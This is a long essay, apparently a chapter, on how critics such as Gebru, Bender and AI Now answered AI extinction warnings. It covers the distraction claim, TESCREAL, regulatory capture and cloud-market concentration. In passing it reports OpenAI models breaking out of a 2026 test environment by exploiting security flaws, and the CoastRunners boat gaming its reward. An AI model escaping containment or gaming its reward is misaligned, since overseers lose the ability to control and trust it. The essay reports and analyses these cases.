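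The bridge comparison is also weaker than it first appears. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind. It hadn't decided to collapse, and people had designed it badly, but engineers did not yet understand how wind could do this and had to study the bridge's behavior to avoid building another like it. Finding the people responsible doesn't explain how the thing they built will behave. Liability also mostly works after the damage, when a company may be unable to pay for it.

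### No aims, or aims that are easy to align?

Critics who say that AI has no aims, any more than a calculator does, aren't saying that developers have succeeded in giving it good ones. Gebru expects AI to make things up, and she doesn't want armies to use it in decisions without thorough checks. Neither she nor Raji and colleagues describe AI as the obedient officials and soldiers that the easy-alignment argument requires.

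Gebru has made one remark that sounds more like the view that alignment is easy. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, she told the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) that they had simply done what OpenAI trained them to do, which was to exploit security flaws, and she blamed the company for failing to isolate the test. But the boat in CoastRunners also did what its training had rewarded, which wasn't what its developers wanted.

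The distinction between having no aims and having obedient ones becomes harder to maintain as AI improves. A critic who thinks AI is mostly incompetent need not ask whom a powerful system would obey, but one who accepts that AI can prove major theorems and still calls it a tool without aims has to explain why it would stay under control. The critic could say that it sometimes won't, just as bridges sometimes fail. But a capable agent that fails in ways its owners can't stop is very close to what safety researchers fear, however people describe its aims. Or the critic could say that competent engineers will keep it under control, which comes close to assuming that alignment is easy.

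## 2023: the claims that extinction warnings distract from harm and serve the companies

Before 2023, the critics mostly dismissed the fear of runaway AI in passing. They had to answer it directly once thousands of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed public warnings about it in spring 2023. Many critics made the distraction claim, that warnings of extinction draw attention, money or lawmaking away from harms AI causes now. They also said the warnings serve the companies.

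### The pause letter and the reply to it

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In it, researchers and business leaders asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed it.

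A critic could have agreed with much of what the signers wrote. They feared "loss of control of our civilization", but also propaganda and job losses. They wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about these risks, and they wanted outside audits, labels on AI-generated content and liability for harm that AI causes.

The dispute began with the letter's first footnote, which cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The paper had warned readers not to imagine a mind behind a model's fluent text, so the signers cited it for nearly the opposite of what it argued.

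Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied on March 31 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, blaming the harms of AI on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three harms they considered urgent. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic text and images reproduce oppression and make information less trustworthy. Power is concentrating in the hands of a few people, which worsens inequality.

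The critics warned of concentrated power and dismissed "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" in the same statement. They denied that such minds existed and based their warning on what the companies were already doing, not on a claim that the minds would obey their owners.

They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output, according to Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. They also agreed with some of the signers' proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought the harm from the hype around them outweighed their benefits.

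In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West similarly objected that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was more worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the American AI market.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell questioned the signers' motives, complaining of a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied any commercial motive. Musk had a clear interest in slowing down OpenAI, but that can't explain why thousands of academics with no AI company signed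 too.

### The extinction statement

A second warning, published on May 30, contained a much simpler claim. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that industry and governments should deal with immediate risks such as misinformation and also confront the risk to human existence.

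Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered on the same day. They accepted that a future system might conceivably go rogue, but denied that this was a global priority. They argued that a "rogue human" could do most of what people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner, because the human would need only AI's help. They thought technology had usually been most dangerous when the people who controlled it used it to gain wealth and power. The executives who signed were well placed to do that, and the rules they proposed would strengthen their position. Lazar and colleagues distrusted anyone who wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

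They then argued that if existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centers at once. If that danger was still far off, as Lazar and colleagues believed most signers thought, more urgent harms should come first.

Executives usually answer the first half by saying that a company that stops alone leaves the field to rivals who care less about safety. That answer is convenient for them, but it could be true, and it is a reason to ask for a global effort rather than a voluntary shutdown. The second half was much more plausible in May 2023, when it was reasonable to think that runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee, than in late 2026, when AI agents were doing days of skilled work unaided. Even a distant danger can deserve early work if the solution takes a long time to find.

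Lazar and colleagues come close to one part of the easy-alignment argument, since they expect people using AI to be more dangerous than AI itself. But they base this on history and timing. They write that the future of AI is within "our collective control", meaning that people can choose what to build. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants godlike AI, which suggests they don't expect it to be safe and obedient.

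### Insincere, false or profitable

In 2023, critics replying to the extinction warnings tended to conflate three accusations: that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, that the warnings are false, and that AI companies gain from them. Each can be true without the others. A flood insurer gains when people fear floods and may also sincerely expect one, but neither fact establishes how high the river will rise.

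It is hard to prove that the warnings were insincere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no product to advertise. Hinton gave up his position at Google. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies jointly asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development, which might well have cost them money (Fortune, 2026). Some executives may still have signed the 2023 statement mainly because it made their products sound powerful. But anyone who calls the warnings in general a marketing trick has to explain why Hinton and Bengio gave them, as well as Altman.

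Whether the warnings are false depends on what AI can do and whether it can have unintended aims, which nobody can determine from who signed them.

The claim that AI companies benefit from extinction warnings is the easiest of the three to believe. Critics who make only this claim need not assume that alignment is easy or take any view on whether AI is controllable, because a company could profit from warnings about a machine it really couldn't control.

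The critics' own argument can also serve companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative and futuristic predictions should not crowd out current problems. Meta was releasing powerful models at the time and had good reason to want regulators not to worry about them. If a company's interest in a claim is enough to discredit it, then the distraction claim is discredited along with the extinction warnings, so it makes more sense to examine both directly.

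### Gebru and Torres on where the fear comes from

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher, turned to the history of the idea in a paper they published in 2024. They wanted to know why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

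- **Transhumanism** is the hope of using technology to enhance people, for example with far longer lives.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** are closely related hopes of spreading into space and creating new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason.
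- **Effective altruism** is a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good.
- **Longtermism** is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out how Gebru and Torres connect these movements. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, first developed transhumanism, and the other movements grew out of it or share many of its members. Gebru and Torres find the same preoccupation with ranking people by intelligence among the eugenicists and in today's movements. They also compare the movements to a religion that promises either paradise, if AGI is designed well and solves every problem, or doom, if it is designed badly and kills everyone. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars behind them.

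Gebru and Torres conclude in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI produces systems that hurt marginalized groups and "centralize power", and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. In their view, the optimists and the doomsayers are on the same side because both tell the public that AGI is coming and that people like themselves should handle it.

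Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives, but both expect AI to transform the world. Democrats and Republicans likewise both believe in elections but remain separate parties. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of longtermism, since 30 years is within the lifetimes of people already born.

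The history also can't show that the fear is mistaken. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and researchers now use both to audit software for racial bias. Regression works because the mathematics is right. Similarly, OpenAI's boat-racing program circled its lagoon for points regardless of what anyone at OpenAI believed about the distant future.

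A claim's origins matter when people have only the speaker's word for it. If an executive says that a secret model is close to superintelligence, it is useful to know that his friends have been expecting superintelligence since the 1990s and that his investors would like to hear it. Origins can also explain why a field studies some questions and neglects others. Gebru and Torres are justified when they use the history in these ways, but they would need separate evidence to show that misalignment risk is small.

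Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a product with a defined purpose because they know what it should and shouldn't do. Nobody can write a full set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres consider such a system inherently unsafe. Many safety researchers would agree with most of this argument, which is close to the opposite of believing that alignment is easy. According to Brennan, Torres, who coined "TESCREAL" with Gebru, even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much the same policy that Yudkowsky wants.

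### Do frightening headlines reduce concern about present harm?

The distraction claim covers at least four things that could run short: public concern, press coverage, money and lawmakers' time. Researchers have properly tested the claim about public concern.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

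Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The catastrophic headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

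| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophic headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
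| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is the study's best evidence for the distraction claim, but it was probably chance, because there was no such drop in the larger third experiment, which used the same question.

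In the third experiment, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about existential risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Both findings suggest that the public is hard to distract from immediate harms.

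An important limit of the experiments is that participants could give every harm a high rating without trading one off against another. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so they have to choose. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, more carefully treats it as evidence about individuals, which leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

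### Press attention, money and law

The evidence for the rest of the distraction claim is much thinner. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

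They find most of these links unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that better than warnings about extinction do. Executives in other industries were already influential, usually while playing down risks. Uuk, one of the researchers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but readers can still check the researchers' reasoning. Its main weakness is that it often treats a lack of evidence for an effect as a reason to doubt the effect exists, although hardly anyone has looked for it.

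Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side. Grunewald compared Google searches before and after the spring of 2023. Searches for AI Now, Whittaker and copyright rose, those for Bender hardly changed, and those for autonomous weapons fell. The critics' Twitter accounts gained followers at least as fast as before. Grunewald estimated that interest in extinction had slightly reduced interest in copyright and slightly increased interest in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, but he warned that other causes could explain these results.

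Searches and followers measure public interest, though, not press coverage. In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Gebru and other advocates complain that technology executives and their publicists have long defined how the media cover risk. A count of news stories by topic over several years could test that complaint. The critics did get press coverage in 2023, since the dispute itself made news. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that took their side and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

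Most of the funding figures come from two foundations. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, or about $330,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

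This is good evidence that the critics' funding did not collapse. It can't show what they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and foundations often plan grants long before they announce them. It also leaves out government research money, corporate grants and the choices of graduate students, who may go where the jobs are. No study has followed these over time, so the claim that extinction warnings draw money away from work on present harms remains largely untested.

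The claim that extinction warnings distract lawmakers from present harms is also largely untested, but they don't appear to have done so in two prominent cases. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the argument, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk.

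The critics have better examples from Britain. Of the four roundtables on risk at the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three dealt with catastrophic risks, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is a fair reason only if they do handle them. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus set aside bias, one of the critics' main subjects, to concentrate on more extreme dangers. But ministers justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with it.

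Protections against present and future risks can also be lost together. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed both its protections against bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. Some people in the fairness and accountability tradition had resisted choosing between present and future risks. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, relays a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

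### Did the companies want the rules they asked for?

Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. It can keep competitors out. Suppose a license to develop AI costs $10 million a year in tests and lawyers. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the license, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. Companies can also get lawmakers to pass a mild law instead of a strict one.

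The accusation that AI companies wanted to keep competitors out goes back to a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023. Altman testified that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. He said the rules should not slow down startups or open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Two weeks later Altman signed the extinction statement, and Lazar and colleagues understandably suspected a plan.

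If OpenAI's call for regulation was a plan, the company didn't stick to it, because it asked for regulation in general and then resisted particular regulations. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act and had told officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous.

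California's SB 1047 was the clearest test, because it dealt with the dangers the executives had warned about. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators weakened the bill, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it might hold back innovation and that the smaller models it ignored could be just as dangerous.

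Companies that were spreading fear to get regulation would have welcomed SB 1047. They could reply that they wanted one federal law rather than fifty state laws, and that may be true. But the bill's $100 million threshold would also have exempted almost every startup, so the bill was a poor way to keep competitors out.

The next California law was milder. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires no license and no approval before a model is released. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law changed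 little for it. A critic might call that regulatory capture through weak rules, though the law also stops Anthropic from quietly dropping the practice.

### The attempt to stop the states

The companies' clearest attempt to shape the law in their favor was a push to block state AI laws, and it had little to do with extinction. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve the ban. It would have covered laws on hiring software and deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk.

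Amba Kak, one of AI Now's leaders, testified in Congress against the ban on state AI laws. Amodei also opposed the ban and called it too blunt, though his company stood to benefit from it like any other. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In this fight the critics and many safety researchers wanted the same thing, and the companies that wanted the ban cited innovation and competition with China. Extinction warnings would not have helped those companies, since a senator who believed the warnings would have wanted more laws rather than fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies depend on such warnings to get their way.

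In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation of AI. Meta also set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Most of the known money has therefore gone toward fewer rules. Anthropic's spending in favor of more rules is at least compatible with wanting rules that suit Anthropic.

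### Anthropic's proposals and David Sacks

The capture charge therefore fits Anthropic best. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the people who evaluate models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

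A bill like this could replace stronger rules with weaker ones, whatever Anthropic intended. Its harshest critics, however, were safety advocates, who believe the extinction warnings but didn't trust the company to write the law. They said the bill was worse than the main one already before Congress.

Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, and he asked for more the following month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

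These rules would restrict Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models in the world, but they might also help it. If every leading company has to wait, the one that is ahead keeps its lead, and customers may prefer a supplier that the government has inspected. Which effect is larger would depend on details such as who chooses the evaluators and whether small developers are exempt.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups.

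Sacks and the critics make the same charge but want opposite policies. Sacks thinks the warnings will lead to too much regulation, and he wants the government to leave AI companies alone. The critics think the warnings will lead to the wrong kind of regulation. They want binding rules on data, labor and market power, which Sacks would like even less. If Congress rejected Amodei's plan as regulatory capture and passed nothing in its place, Sacks would get what he wants without the critics getting any of the rules they seek.

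## Market control: the argument from 2023 to 2026

The critics' most detailed argument about corporate power concerns markets, and much of it comes from the AI Now Institute. In April 2023, about three weeks after the pause letter, the institute published *Confronting Tech Power*. The report argued that "There is no AI without Big Tech", a term it used mainly for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

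AI Now said these companies had three advantages. They hold detailed records of what people do online, which help them build consumer products. They own most of the computing power that AI developers need. They also benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China, because politicians who see them as national assets want to help them rather than restrain them. AI Now called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rented servers from the big companies and mostly hoped to be bought by one.

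AI Now returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Artificial Power*, in which Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) found that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years. They listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two companies backed by larger ones, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also called AI a bubble, with little demand and no profitable uses in sight, but they expected the largest companies to gain even if the boom ended, because they would still own the data centers and the software that everyone uses.

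In the report's summary, the AI Now Institute wrote that the industry's plans would take power away from much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". The argument therefore holds even if AI is disobedient or unreliable, as long as customers keep paying for it.

### Five layers of the industry

An AI product depends on several industries. Chipmakers make the chips that do the calculations, and cloud companies put them in data centers and rent them out. Developers use the rented chips and enormous amounts of data to train models, which other companies build into products.

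The market shares below come from Mizuho Securities, an investment bank; Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending; Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic; and the 2024 US court ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

| Layer | Largest companies | Share | Source and date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, whose chips TSMC manufactures in Taiwan | 70% to 95% of AI chips | Mizuho, 2024 |
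| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% of world spending | Synergy, late 2025 |
| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft and other owners of large platforms | No agreed measure | |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% of business spending on language models | Menlo, late 2025 |
| Distribution | Google in search, Microsoft in office software, Apple in phones | Google: about 89% of US searches | Court ruling, for 2020 |

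Market shares for models change fastest. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half of this market in 2023, so the 2025 figures may already be out of date.

A company that controls one layer can use it to strengthen its position in another. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, describes several ways of doing this. Nvidia's programming software works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite a lot of code. By Nvidia's count, four million developers were using the software in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also design AI chips but only rent them out, so a developer who adapts a model to Amazon's chips is tied to Amazon's cloud.

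Data can serve the same purpose. In March 2023 Microsoft threatened to cut off customers' access to its Bing search data if they used it to build rival AI search tools. Brennan and colleagues also describe how the cloud helps sell models. The consulting firm Deloitte, which builds software for governments, has a partnership with Google's cloud business. When a government client wants AI, it is easiest for Deloitte to add Google's Gemini, even if another company's model is better.

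Some of these links are weaker than AI Now suggests. Google trained Gemini on its own chips, so a rich enough company can do without Nvidia. Brennan and colleagues also argue that AI startups can't reach customers without Big Tech's infrastructure, and cite OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, even though OpenAI owned no phone operating system or dominant search engine. OpenAI did rent its servers from Microsoft, so startups' dependence on Big Tech is clearer in cloud computing than in distribution.

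### Amazon's first $4 billion

The partnerships between cloud companies and model developers show this dependence most clearly. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of the money came back to the investors as payment for cloud services, which the FTC's staff call "circular spending". Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting anything it promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion. It also agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested.

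Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic is an example. Suppose that supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon a hypothetical 60 cents. Amazon pays Anthropic $4 billion for shares. Over the following years, Anthropic pays Amazon $4 billion for computing, which costs Amazon $2.4 billion to supply. Amazon ends up with $4 billion worth of shares for $2.4 billion and can report $4 billion in cloud sales. If Amazon gives Anthropic a large discount, it spends more for each dollar it receives and gains less. The FTC found that some partners' discounts were considerably larger than the cloud companies advertised.

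Amazon also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. If Anthropic had failed, Amazon would have lost the value of its shares but kept the servers. One cloud company noted in an internal document that, in such a case, it could resell the computing power or use it itself.

A cloud company told reporters that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its partner's cloud spending. But FTC staff read internal documents in which several companies treated the two as linked. The partner's cloud spending came first in one list of reasons for a partnership.

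The partnerships also gave cloud companies information that could help them prepare to compete with their own customers. Depending on the partnership, they could see a developer's finances, learn its training methods or use its models' output to train their own models. One cloud company wrote that its partnership provided a "crystal ball" into what AI developers would need in future.

Anthropic's partnership with Amazon is more likely to hurt companies outside it than Anthropic, which needed computing power and would have had to pay someone for it. A rival cloud company can't win spending that Anthropic has already promised to Amazon, and a new developer without a rich partner may have to pay more for the same chips.

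Later deals were far larger. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. These deals support AI Now's view that money circulates among a few companies. But a customer that promises a supplier $250 billion also has power over it, because the supplier would struggle to find another buyer for so many servers.

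### What "open" AI leaves closed

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), later revised for *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that open-weight models don't end dependence on the big companies. They accepted that openness has real benefits, since outsiders can examine, reuse and adapt an open model. But they argued that it doesn't make the AI market more equal, because it doesn't give anyone the computing power, data and labor needed to build such a model.

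The critics also distinguish degrees of openness. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published the training data and code for its Pythia models. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but it kept the training data secret and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a license. Even with EleutherAI's data and code, a university needs thousands of hours of computing time to reproduce the models.

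Widder and his co-authors think companies can profit from openness as well. Many developers build AI with PyTorch, free software that Meta created. Meta can easily use their improvements, and people it might hire already know its tools. Companies have also cited openness when asking lawmakers to exempt them from AI rules.

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model to summarize patients' records. It can keep the records on its own computers, and the developer can't raise the price or withdraw the model. But when the model becomes outdated, the hospital can't train a better one. It has to wait for a company to release one, and that company may stop giving models away.

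Widder and his co-authors are right about the next model, but they say less about the one the hospital already has. If a free model is good enough, nobody can charge the hospital much for another of the same quality. So even if only a few companies can afford to build open-weight models, those models can limit what the big companies charge.

### What the competition authorities found

Several AI Now members joined the FTC in 2021 to advise its chair, Lina Khan, on AI, and left around the end of 2022. Khan was still chair when the FTC opened its study of the partnerships in January 2024. The FTC therefore did not come to agree with AI Now entirely independently, although it could demand internal documents that AI Now had never seen.

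The staff wrote that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud companies and could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Khan was more definite, saying in the FTC's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in". *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part and stressed that AI might drive economic growth. Three days later President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC.

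Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its 21-month *Cloud services market investigation* in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud services, according to BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* (2025). City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* reported that the market was worth £10.5 billion and that both companies objected to the findings.

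The CMA also found that customers had trouble switching cloud providers. According to Euronews (2025), Microsoft charges fees when customers run its software on another company's cloud, which affects the price Amazon or Google can offer. The CMA recommended investigating whether to give Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the CMA write special rules for each company.

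In 2026 the UK Competition and Markets Authority took a milder course, accepting voluntary commitments on cloud services and deciding to investigate only Microsoft's office software. The law firm Steptoe points out in its commentary, *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, that the cloud market has no single monopolist, since Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete in it.

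On October 16, 2026, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give strategic market status to Microsoft's business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that the resulting rules could cover how Microsoft bundles its products and how easily customers can combine them with other companies' AI services. The consultation has since closed.

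The AI Now Institute had complained about this sort of outcome in *A Roadmap for Action*, the final chapter of *Artificial Power*, writing that regulators had made the "right noises" about AI but had seldom acted. The CMA had also looked at Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection and at Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, and had closed all three cases. AI Now blames legal tests written for ordinary mergers. These tests often miss the control a company can gain by supplying computing power or hiring away a startup's staff.

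American courts have also been reluctant to break up companies. Brennan and colleagues counted the government's cases against Google and Meta as major victories. But in September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because he thought AI companies could now compete with Google. He ordered Google to share some data with rivals instead. In November another judge ruled that Meta did not have an illegal monopoly.

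The authorities broadly confirmed AI Now's account of who depends on whom, but they did not confirm that the AI partnerships were illegal and have done much less about them than AI Now wanted.

### Cheap models, some of them Chinese

The strongest evidence against the critics' account is that AI prices are falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices fell much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

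Price cuts this fast suggest that companies face serious competition, but they don't prove it, since a monopolist whose costs collapse may also charge less. Customers have also been switching. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor.

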